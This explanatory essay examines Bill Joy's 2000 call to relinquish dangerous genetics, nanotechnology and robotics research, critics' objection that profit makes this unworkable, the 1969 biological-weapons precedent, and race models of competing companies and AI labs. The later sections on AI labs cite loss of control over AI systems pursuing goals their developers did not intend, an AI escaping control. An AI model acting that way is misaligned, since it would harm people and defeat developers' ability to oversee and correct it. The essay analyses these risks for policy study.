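# Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies, and the objection that profit makes it unworkable

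## What Joy proposed in 2000 and what he said about money

Bill Joy is an American computer engineer who co-founded Sun Microsystems in 1982 and became its chief scientist. He had played a large part in developing Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student, and at Sun he worked on microprocessors and the Java programming language. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, an essay in the April issue of Wired magazine, Joy (2000) argued that some lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had become so dangerous that people should give them up. Critics answered that people and companies who stand to get rich from such work will not hold back, but Joy had already conceded much of that objection in the essay.

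Joy's worry dated from the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would merge with robots or become them. A year later Joy gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In the printed version (Joy 2000, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*), he describes much the same dangers but asks only for a discussion of what people want to become. His call to stop some research came in the Wired essay, which made news largely because he had written it. Markoff (2000) noted in the New York Times that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while almost all technologists in the computer industry expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

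### The danger Joy described

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines, under the abbreviation GNR. He compared them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. A state that wanted a nuclear bomb needed materials that were nearly impossible to get and information that other states guarded. Biological and chemical weapons programs tended to need large plants. These requirements meant that few people could do great harm, and they gave outsiders something to look for. Joy argued that GNR technologies have no such requirements and that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them."

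The other half of the argument is self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a machine that can copy itself keeps multiplying after its release, so the damage no longer depends on how much of it someone could afford to make. Together, the two halves mean that a small group, or one person, could do harm on a scale that once took a government. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

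Joy described a different disaster for each field. In genetics it was a designed plague, like the one a grieving biologist releases in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. In nanotechnology it was "gray goo", tiny replicating machines that spread until they destroy the biosphere. In robotics it was a population of machines that were more capable than people and could copy themselves. He thought computing power might make such machines possible by 2030. Some of his forecasts have proved wrong. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen. The argument about restraint does not depend on his dates, only on there being some technology that is very dangerous, easy to copy and worth a lot of money.

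Joy considered two alternatives before concluding that people should give up dangerous technologies. One was to settle other planets quickly, but this would leave most people behind on Earth, and the settlers might take the problem with them. The other was to build defenses. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself.

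### His four proposals

Joy called for "relinquishment", by which he meant deliberately not developing technologies judged too dangerous and not pursuing the knowledge that leads to them. Governments had banned weapons before, but Joy's more radical proposal was that people consider "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", which he knew scientists would strongly dislike. He did not want to abolish whole fields. He wrote that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care, and his main fear about genetic engineering was that it could give people the power to create a plague. But the essay does not list what to give up or say who should draw up such a list. Readers can take it as a call to ban a few techniques or to end most nanotechnology, and the second would cost industry far more.

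Next he asked for verification, a way to check that people who say they have stopped really have. Enforcement would take a system like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", and inspectors would have to look at computer networks as well as buildings. Joy saw that this would be hard. Nuclear weapons work had been fairly easy to tell apart from civilian work, and radioactivity reveals a test, but with GNR the same laboratory and methods may serve a medicine or a weapon, which makes verification harder. The biological weapons treaty was also a weaker model than his wording suggests, because it had no inspection system of its own in 2000, and talks to give it one failed the following year.

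Inspection on that scale would conflict with companies' need to protect proprietary information, whose commercial value depends on secrecy. A firm that opens its laboratory to inspectors may also expose its secrets to rivals. Joy proposed making openness acceptable, "presumably by providing new forms of protection for intellectual property", but did not say what these might be. This is the least developed of his four proposals, although it matters a good deal, because companies that expect to lose their secrets through inspection have strong reason to fight it.

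Finally, he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations "even at high personal cost". He was following Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy wrote that if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world worse, he would have a moral duty to stop making it, and that he could imagine that day coming.

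Joy's essay called for enforcement as well as individual conscience. He proposed the oath as part of verification, alongside inspections, because people inside the laboratories would notice what inspectors missed. He did not explain who would do the enforcing, or why governments and companies with money at stake would agree to it.

### What he said about money

Joy took the profit motive into account. He pointed out that the older weapons had come mostly from government laboratories, whereas GNR technologies were being developed "almost exclusively" by companies. The physicists of the atomic bomb project had begun out of fear that Hitler would get the weapon first. In Joy's account, the people developing GNR technologies faced no such enemy and were driven by "great financial rewards and global competition". He also expected molecular electronics, circuits built from single molecules, to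 become "enormously lucrative" within the decade and draw investment into all of nanotechnology.

Joy also said that the dangers had been in print for years but hardly anyone had heard of them, because "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers." Money would therefore affect what people knew as well as what they built. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, conducted by the editor Casey Walker for the Wild Duck Review, he observed that universities were getting involved with companies and that researchers now pursued most things with commercial use in mind. He said the disaster he feared most was "some sort of normal business venture that has an unforeseen outcome that is disastrous".

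Joy went further shortly before the essay came out, when he told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world. He came close to conceding that relinquishment would fail where most of the work was going on.

Profit can be an obstacle even though a catastrophe would ruin investors along with everyone else. Joy outlined the reason to Walker, saying that people can each behave in a way that is "rational and reasonable" while the sum of what they do is unacceptable. For example, suppose five shops on a street sell fireworks. Each earns $1,000 a season from them, and each shop's sales add enough fire risk to cost all five shops, including itself, an average of $400 each. If all five sell, each earns $1,000 and bears $2,000 of risk, for a loss of $1,000. If none sells, nobody loses anything. But a shop that stops alone gives up its $1,000 and still bears $1,600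 of risk from the other four, so it ends up $600 worse off than if it had kept selling.

This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each gains by continuing. It arises because most of the cost of a shop's sales is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. The shop collects the whole $1,000 but bears only $400 of the damage, while its neighbors bear the other $1,600. A shop that decides on its own to stop selling, when no outside body can compel it, practices voluntary restraint. A town ban on sales by all five shops would be a common rule, a limit that binds every seller at once, and would leave each shop better off. Relinquishment here would mean that nobody makes the dangerous firework or works out how to make a bigger one.

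Joy saw a difference between his problem and ordinary cases of this kind, one that makes his problem harder. Pollution builds up from many small contributions, so if most people cut back, most of the harm goes away. With a self-replicating technology, he told Walker, the threat comes directly from individual behavior. Persuading four developers out of five to stop would improve the odds, but the fifth could still cause the entire catastrophe, so partial success might count for rather little.

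The essay also discusses, in a footnote, making developers pay for the harm they cause. Joy cites David Forrest, who had studied how to regulate nanotechnology under strict liability. Under that rule, whoever causes damage pays for it, whether or not they were careless. Forrest reasoned that no developer could cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere, so in theory nobody should ever develop the technology. In practice, a company can lose no more than it owns, and it may go ahead because others would pay the rest. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, "not a comforting thought".

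### The precedent: biological weapons

Joy countered with what he called a "shining example of relinquishment", the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced on November 25, 1969. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He limited research to defense, such as immunization, and told the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. He did not wait for other countries to do the same, although in the written version, Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he promised that American intelligence would keep watching their programs. The decision helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention,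 which bans the whole category. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

Joy thought the United States gave up biological weapons because they take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so a country that develops them also arms its future enemies. The arms-control scholar Jonathan Tucker found a similar motive plausible in *Biological warfare*, his review of a history of the American program for Issues in Science and Technology: planners feared that poorer states would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". He gave little credit to the public reasons for the decision, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person and field trials had shown them to be fairly predictable. In one Pacific test, a cloud of infectious bacteria 32 miles long drifted more than 60 miles before it lost its potency. Tucker also suspected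 that Nixon wanted to deflect criticism of the Vietnam War.

If Tucker is right, the precedent is in one way stronger than Joy presented it, because the United States gave up a weapon that worked after working on it for 25 years. But the country also had a large nuclear arsenal, so it stood to gain if nobody had a cheap substitute.

The bigger problem for Joy is that biological weapons had no commercial market. The government that renounced them had funded them and was their only customer, so it could simply order the program to end. No investors lost a growing business, and no rival firm was ready to take over the buyers. Even Fort Detrick, the center of the program, found new work in cancer research, as Byron (2012) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. A company asked to abandon a profitable gene technology or a more capable machine is in a very different position. Joy knew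 this, and wrote that the major task would be to apply the lessons to technologies that are "naturally much more commercial than military".

Nixon had also asked for less than Joy did. He gave up weapons but kept the research, which he expected to advance immunization. His decision did not require leaving any branch of knowledge unexplored.

The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly continued its offensive program. Ed Regis, whose book Tucker was reviewing, called Nixon's decision a grand failure for that reason. Tucker thought this too harsh, since many more states would probably have pursued germ weapons if the United States had not made them disreputable. Tucker's judgment of the treaty as arms control seems better, but the treaty is a less reassuring model for technologies where a single violator might be enough to cause a disaster.

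### Joy after the essay

In 1999, the year before the essay appeared, Joy and two colleagues founded HighBAR Ventures, a venture capital firm, meaning one that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large. He left Sun in 2003 and in January 2005 became a partner at another such firm, Kleiner Perkins, where he invested in green energy. None of this contradicts the essay, which asked people to give up certain dangerous work, not investing. But his thinking about remedies moved toward the market. By 2004, according to the New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004), he wanted to force businesses doing risky research to insure themselves against catastrophe, which would add the danger to their costs whether or not their scientists had taken an oath.

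## The critics' argument, step by step

Most critics who called relinquishment unworkable gave profit as one reason among several, and some did not mention it. The argument that Joy's proposal will fail because of profit has to be pieced together from several critics' writings.

### How much each critic made of money

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made the argument most plainly in *Accelerating AI* (2010), ten years after Joy's essay. He gave four reasons why scientists would not swear or keep an oath to avoid dangerous work on artificial intelligence. Many would refuse to swear it because they did not believe Joy's forecasts. Governments would not let their scientists honor it, because advances in computing matter too much to national defense. Scientists left to themselves would probably break it for the "substantial payoffs" private industry offers. And those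 who wanted to comply would find it hard, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

Only one of these reasons is about money, and the other three don't depend on it. McGinnis came back to money once, when he argued that a country would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents because AI has lucrative uses in more areas than nuclear research does. But his main reason was military, and it would hold even if AI research paid badly. He wrote in his paper's abstract that giving up AI "would empower the worst nations on earth".

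Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, gave money more weight. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he called the advancing technologies "roads paved with gold" and wrote that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Even so, he put the relief of suffering first and treated economic gain as a further motive. He asked whether anyone would tell cancer patients that their treatments had been canceled because terrorists might misuse the same methods. He also had two objections that do not depend on profit. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend toward smaller parts in every industry, so there is no single project to stop, and that a broad ban would push the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people.

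Three years later, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) repeated both phrases to a committee of the House of Representatives and added that the economic imperative was the primary force driving technology. To stop it, he said, "We would have to repeal capitalism". The phrases about suicide and capitalism both concern technological progress as a whole. Neither shows that giving up one dangerous technique would ruin a company, and Kurzweil did not think it would, since he wanted people to give up some such techniques.

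The philosopher Max More replied within weeks of Joy's essay, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits such as aging. More thought global relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them enormous benefits and military capabilities, he argued, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. Somebody would have to stop companies, governments and hidden groups, but he did not say that the companies would carry on for the money. His ethical objection was that billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. Although developers can profit because patients pay for cures, patients would want the cures even if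 nobody got rich, so More's case does not depend on the profit motive.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought it hopeless to decide in advance which technologies to give up. In passages quoted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that even with decades of hindsight, people cannot settle whether cars have been good or bad on balance. His objection is close to McGinnis's point about unpredictable discoveries and does not depend on the profit motive.

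### The premises

None of these critics set out the profit objection in full. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Whoever develops the dangerous technology stands to gain a great deal from it.
2. Most of the harm it may do falls on other people.
3. Relinquishment prevents the harm only if nearly every developer capable of the work holds back.
4. The gain will draw in at least one capable developer.

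Therefore, relinquishment will not prevent the harm.

If giving up dangerous technologies requires nearly everyone to hold back, and someone will not, it follows almost immediately that the plan is unworkable. Strictly, one exception must also be enough to make it fail. The large gain and the harm to others are meant to explain why someone will not hold back, so a reader can accept that dangerous technologies are lucrative and still reject the conclusion.

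But the gain may be smaller than it looks, because it is only the amount a developer would earn from the dangerous technique beyond what it would earn from its next best option. Suppose a dangerous way of making a drug would earn a company $100 million and a safer way would earn $95 million. The company gives up only $5 million by choosing the safer way, so the temptation to choose the dangerous one is weak. If there is no safer way, the company gives up $100 million minus whatever it could earn from some other product.

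The claim about harm would be false if developers had to pay for the damage they caused. The claim holds even for the disasters Joy described, which would kill the developer along with everyone else, because nearly all of the deaths would be other people's. But someone who believed that an experiment had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, himself included, would be unlikely to run it for a bonus. Money should work best on people who already think the danger is small or doubtful. The profit objection therefore relies on another of McGinnis's reasons, that many scientists would not believe Joy's forecasts.

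The appeal of further gain may also weaken as people grow richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reviews growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which people can invent either ordinary products or safety measures. An extra dollar adds less to the welfare of someone who is already rich, so under fairly standard assumptions a wealthier society accepts slower growth in exchange for better odds of survival. Clancy notes that health has taken a rising share of research spending, which fits the models, although the evidence is only correlational. But the models describe what a society would choose for itself, and a developer who keeps the gain and passes on most of the risk faces a different choice. The models are therefore at most evidence that a rich public would support limits on developers.

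Whether nearly everyone must hold back depends partly on the technology, since a single violator may be enough to defeat relinquishment if the technology copies itself. It also depends on what relinquishment is supposed to achieve. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them for long. He wrote that attempts to keep military research apart from open research succeeded for perhaps half a decade, and he thought this showed that prohibition was futile. Clancy, who quotes him, replies that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. A pause that ends when one developer resumes work has failed as permanent relinquishment, but it may have lasted long enough for others to build a defense.

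The remaining premise, that at least one developer will be drawn in, is more plausible when there are many developers. Suppose that each has a 95 percent chance of holding back and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them hold back is about 77 percent with five developers, about 36 percent with 20, and below 1 percent with 100. Real developers do not decide independently, because one that goes ahead puts pressure on its rivals, and a law can restrain all of them together, but their number still matters a good deal. McGinnis assumed there were many, because he thought people could do AI research in a garage and colleges could afford it. In 2024, Clancy wrote that major laboratories outside the universities were driving progress in AI. If only a handful of organizations can do the most advanced work, a limit on it would have to bind far fewer parties than McGinnis supposed.

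### Temptation and competition

The premise that someone will be drawn in can mean two things. In the temptation version, people want the money. McGinnis had this in mind when he predicted that scientists left to themselves would break their oath for what industry would pay. In the competition version, even a developer willing to stop must continue, because otherwise its rivals will take its customers and put it out of business. This is what Kurzweil meant by "economic suicide."

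One way to tell the two apart is to ask what a developer would do if it were certain that all its rivals had stopped. A developer that was only afraid of falling behind would stop too. One that wanted the money would carry on, and might be keener than before because it would have the whole market to itself. The fireworks shops described earlier are a case of temptation, since each shop is $600 better off selling even if the other four have stopped. It would be a case of competition if one owner disliked the trade and would happily forgo the $600, but her regular customers would do all their shopping elsewhere if the other shops had fireworks and she didn't. She might then have to sell fireworks to stay open.

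The difference affects which remedies work. Telling this owner that fireworks are dangerous will not help, because she already agrees. She needs assurance that the other shops will stop, and she might welcome a town ban. An owner who simply wants the $600 has reason to oppose the ban and, once it passes, to sell fireworks from the back room. A common rule can therefore remove the pressure of competition without removing the temptation to profit, so it still needs inspectors and penalties.

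Kurzweil supported the competition version of the argument with evidence from his own business. One of his companies sold speech recognition software, and he told the committee that each slightly more intelligent release sold better than the last. The previous release would fetch perhaps a quarter of the current price, and he could not give away the one before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed close in quality, while others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business.

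Kurzweil's example is one founder's account of one market, but it is believable, and it is strong evidence against voluntary restraint by a single company. It is weak evidence against a rule that makes all companies slow down together, because the old version lost most of its value when customers could buy a better one. If no company had been allowed to release the better one, the old version would have remained the best on the market and could presumably have kept its price. Customers would have been worse off, and the companies would have lost some sales from upgrades, but none would have failed because it fell behind its competitors.

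### Brown and Duguid on what slows technology

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed with Joy for nearly the opposite reason. They thought he had made technology look harder to stop than it is. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him and other digital futurists of "tunnel vision", by which they meant looking at a technology in isolation from the governments, courts, markets and social movements that shape it. They were not answering the profit objection, but their argument also counts against it, because anyone who assumes that a large gain will always attract developers may be ignoring the same institutions.

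Nuclear power was their main example. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home, but protesters, worried neighbors, regulators and treaties sharply slowed the industry's growth. Brown and Duguid (2001) added in *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of the reply, that experts in 1974 still expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The actual number was around 100. They also listed the interests of gas and coal producers among the possible sources of opposition, so profit can support restraint when a technology threatens a rival industry.

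Their other example was genetic engineering. In 1999 it had looked like an unstoppable and lucrative business, but within about a year Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds and companies were facing consumer boycotts. The most striking case was StarLink, an engineered corn licensed by Aventis CropScience. The grain company Archer Daniels Midland turned away carloads of grain for fear that they contained traces of StarLink. Brown and Duguid reported that Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing the corn and that dealing with the contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions.

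These cases show that the prospect of profit does not guarantee a technology's success. But neither technology disappeared. About 100 reactors were running, and, as Joy noted, American regulators had already approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release. Severely slowing an industry may be enough when the harm grows with the industry's size, but it may not be enough when one laboratory could start a plague.

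Public resistance may also come too late. Much of the resistance to nuclear power came after accidents, and Aventis paid for StarLink after the corn had spread. With a self-replicating technology, the first accident to alarm the public could be the catastrophe itself. Brown and Duguid answered that early replicators would be weak and would depend on special surroundings that people could control, so society would have time to respond. That seems reasonable for tiny machines that nobody yet knew how to build. It is less reassuring for an engineered virus, which can already reproduce in people, though Brown and Duguid pointed out that people can organize against an epidemic. Their confidence about robots rested partly on the claim that computers were almost as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old, which now looks wrong.

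They thought society would have to work to restrain technology. They asked for "radically new institutions" and considered individual scientists' refusal to do dangerous work a weak response to a threat as large as the one Joy described.

### What Joy could reply

Joy could have agreed with the critics about individual refusal. McGinnis called the oath Joy's main idea for carrying out relinquishment, and Brown and Duguid also wrote as if Joy were relying mostly on people of conscience. In his Wired essay, however, Joy proposed the oath to support inspections. An oath that many would break is a poor substitute for enforcement, but it could still help inspectors, who might need only one honest employee to learn what was going on in a laboratory.

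Joy could also have accepted most of the profit objection, since he had already conceded the profit motive. If private gain is large and most of the harm falls on others, voluntary restraint will probably fail. Joy needed that conclusion too, because he would have had little reason to ask for inspectors if voluntary restraint were likely to work.

To defeat Joy's actual proposal, the critics also need the premise that nobody can establish and enforce a common rule. McGinnis argued for this. He pointed out that international institutions could not verify a ban on making nuclear bombs, even though a bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies. AI research needs less equipment and can reach its goal by many routes, so he expected verification to be far harder. This is a serious argument, but it concerns secrecy and the rivalry of states, so it would apply even to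 a government laboratory that never sold anything.

Profit matters again at a later stage, because companies with money at stake may lobby against a rule, refuse to open their laboratories or look for ways around the limits. Joy nevertheless thought verification was "not an unsolvable" problem. He and McGinnis therefore disagree mostly about whether enforcement is possible, and their views are fairly close on whether scientists will voluntarily turn down money.

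### What the critics wanted instead

Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, giving up specific dangerous techniques while the wider field continues. He thought that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad relinquishment should be. One example he gave was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, founded by Eric Drexler, that nanotechnologists should not develop anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating machines that carry their own instructions for replication. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", each machine would need instructions from a secure central server to replicate. Kurzweil acknowledged that living organisms cannot work this way. The design would therefore not prevent the engineered plague that Joy feared. For the remaining dangers, Kurzweil relied on regulators,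 police surveillance and new defenses. He was somewhat reassured by the experience with computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

Fine-grained relinquishment answers part of the profit objection well. A company that gives up one design but keeps the rest of its business loses much less than one that has to leave the field, so it has less reason to cheat and less to fear from rivals.

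But the forbidden technique may be the profitable one. Kurzweil told the committee that tiny robots would be useful only in billions or trillions, and that self-replication was the cheapest way to make that many. A manufacturer that used the broadcast architecture could still have its robots copy themselves, but it would have to run the server and accept the limits the server imposed. If a rival could save money by leaving the server out, the same temptation and competition would return on a smaller scale. Max More thought there might be room for voluntary limits of this kind where a safer path was available, and he mentioned Drexler's idea of machines that stop working without a rare ingredient. But he expected less cautious developers to refuse even these limits, so he concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to have defenses ready.

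Kurzweil's own case against broad bans makes his alternative, fine-grained relinquishment, harder to defend. He argued that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, and he quoted with approval a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, saying that society cannot discard the bad parts and keep the good ones, though he rejected Kaczynski's conclusions. If that were true of every technique, fine-grained relinquishment would fail for the same reason as the broad kind. Kurzweil's best reply is that the degree of entanglement varies. Chemistry, computing and medicine depend on one another in too many ways to separate, but an engineer can leave the replication code out of a machine without giving up any of them. Fine-grained relinquishment is most promising where designers can remove the dangerous feature. It is least promising where cures and weapons require the same knowledge,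 as in much of biology.

McGinnis preferred that the American government fund "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would not of its own accord decide to harm people. He doubted that a prize would work, because the government could not define the goal clearly enough to judge who had won. He modeled the program on the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The program would start small and grow if it produced results. He thought that if friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help people find ways to guard against more dangerous kinds.

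This plan is attractive because it does not need everyone's agreement. A grant can persuade one laboratory to do safer work even if every other laboratory ignores the program, whereas a single holdout might make relinquishment fail. But the plan needs the safer projects to stay ahead, and McGinnis had already said that industry's payoffs would be large enough to make scientists break an oath. Those payoffs could also tempt the scientists a small grant program was trying to attract, and a company that expected to earn more without the safeguards could decline the grant.

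## How competition punishes a company that slows down alone

Kurzweil calls it "economic suicide" for a company to hold back while its rivals carry on. How much the company loses depends mainly on how much it would have gained by being first.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies are developing the same dangerous technology, and the prize for winning is worth 100 units (billions of dollars, for example). Each company can go slowly, leaving time for safety work, or go fast. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize, is 5 percent if both go slowly, 20 percent if one goes fast and 35 percent if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a fast company has a 90 percent chance of beating a slow one, and two companies moving at the same speed split the prize.

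When both companies go slowly, the prize of 100 survives with probability 0.95 and each gets half of it, so each can expect 47.5. When only one goes fast, the prize survives with probability 0.8. The fast company can then expect 0.8 × 0.9 × 100, or 72, and the slow one 0.8 × 0.1 × 100, or 8. When both go fast, the prize survives with probability 0.65, so each can expect 32.5.

| A company's expected payoff | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
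|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 47.5 | 8 |
| It goes fast | 72 | 32.5 |

Each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and expect 32.5 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both went slowly.

Now suppose one of them slows down. The chance of catastrophe falls from 35 to 20 percent, which is good for everybody else. But the company's payoff falls from 32.5 to 8, while its rival's rises from 32.5 to 72, because the rival benefits from the lower risk and gets most of the market without giving anything up.

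When a company speeds up while its rival stays slow, it loses 7.5 from the extra risk, because its half of the prize is now 15 percentage points less likely to survive. It gains 32 from better odds of winning, so it comes out 24.5 ahead. The rival loses the same 32, plus 7.5 from a risk it did nothing to create, which is an externality. The 32 is a transfer from the rival to the faster company, and it makes speeding up attractive.

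The transfer depends on the fast company's 0.9 chance of beating a slow one. Call that chance *w*. Against a slow rival, a company can expect 80*w* if it goes fast and 47.5 if it goes slowly, so going fast is better only if *w* is above about 0.594. Against a fast rival, it can expect 80(1 − *w*) if it goes slowly and 32.5 if it goes fast, so going slowly is better only if *w* is below about 0.594. (The two thresholds coincide because of the numbers chosen, and would usually differ.) If *w* is below 0.594, then, going slowly is best whatever the rival does, and there is no race.

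Whether the companies race depends on how unevenly the prize is split, not on its size. A prize of 1,000 would make every payoff ten times as large, so the comparisons would come out the same. But if the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, a company that speeds up against a slow rival can expect 46.4, less than the 47.5 it could expect before speeding up, even though it still wins nine times out of ten. Both companies then go slowly, although the total profit at stake is the same.

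The size of the prize makes no difference only when the companies have nothing else to lose. If a catastrophe would also destroy a valuable existing business or kill the people making the decision, a larger prize does more to outweigh that loss.

A rule that made both companies go slowly would raise each one's expected payoff by 15. Companies that cared only about money would have reason to accept it, provided each trusted it to bind the other. A large enough fine for going fast would also work.

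### Gan's model of three AI labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models the same problem in more detail for companies that train the most capable AI systems. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

The baseline has three labs, each with its own compute (chips, data centers and electricity), which doubles every six months. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capabilities research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A larger share for capabilities research shortens the takeoff, but less than proportionally. A lab that halves this share from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, partly because it has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

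The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Some of the danger comes from using a capable system, and some from each step up to a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces both. After a year of safety research at the baseline rate, the hazard at every later level of capability is about 36 percent of what it would have been without that research. Going slowly gives people more safety knowledge when each new capability arrives, but it also exposes them for longer to the danger from systems already in use. At the baseline settings the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the total risk. A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them.

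If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Finishing a month sooner would gain each lab 0.25 percent of its expected payoff by bringing in its money earlier and another 2.5 percent by improving its odds of winning, for a total of 2.75 percent. The lab weighs this gain against the extra danger, but counts only the danger's effect on its own payoff. Because its research produces only a third of the industry's hazard, it will accept another month of delay only if the same delay at all three labs would cut total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

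A common rule slows all the labs together, so it doesn't change any lab's odds of winning, and it takes all of the hazard into account. The labs as a group would accept a month of delay for a cut of 0.25 points, one thirty-third of what a racing lab requires. The racing lab's required cut is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the strength of the contest and *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule, the required cut is *r*.

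In the baseline, the three racing labs put half of their compute into research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they put 0.06 percent into research, take 69 months and run a 5.8 percent risk. Gan calculates this rule from the labs' own financial interests alone, leaving out everyone else's losses, yet it nearly halts research at first. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would reduce the risk only to 47 percent.

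In the model, risk also rises with the number of labs. Two racing labs would put 11 percent of their compute into research and run a 53 percent risk. Four or five would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and run an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself add danger. If each lab brings its own hazard, the share of compute going to research can fall as labs join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, with up to five labs.

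### How much of the race is due to the contest

Racing labs go too fast for two reasons: they compete for the prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Gan tried to separate these effects by removing one at a time. If the prize went to a lab at random, regardless of speed, the risk would fall from 75 to about 12 percent. That drop is 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, which suggests that competition for the prize explains nearly all of the difference.

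But the answer depends on which cause is removed first, because the two multiply each other. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still in place. Removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs a safety benefit three times as large to offset any private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning. Gan also repeated the calculation for a world in which racing at full speed carries a 25 percent risk.

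| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by removing it after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

The averages give a fairer picture than the 91 percent figure alone. They suggest that competition is the larger cause of the gap only when the danger is very high. When the danger is more moderate, making labs responsible for the damage they might do would on average close more of the gap than making the market less winner-take-all.

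Voluntary restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule. When one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals keep racing each other and slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similarly small share. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent under a common limit at that level.

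Gan's formulas also imply that the lab would hurt itself by slowing down alone. It would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff would fall by roughly a fifth, even though the payoff would be more likely to survive, while each rival's would about double. The penalty is milder than in the two-company example because a losing lab keeps its other business, but it would still be hard to defend to shareholders.

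In the model, open source would slow the labs to the coordinated pace without anyone ordering them to. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, bringing forward the industry's payoff and adding to the industry's danger in the same proportion. Each lab would then weigh payoff against danger in the same way as someone setting a common rule for all of them.

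Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. Joy would have had a more basic objection, since the catastrophe in Gan's model is an AI system that escapes its developers' control, whereas Joy also feared people who would use published knowledge to do harm. Publishing everything might end the race among the labs while giving everyone else the knowledge he wanted to restrict.

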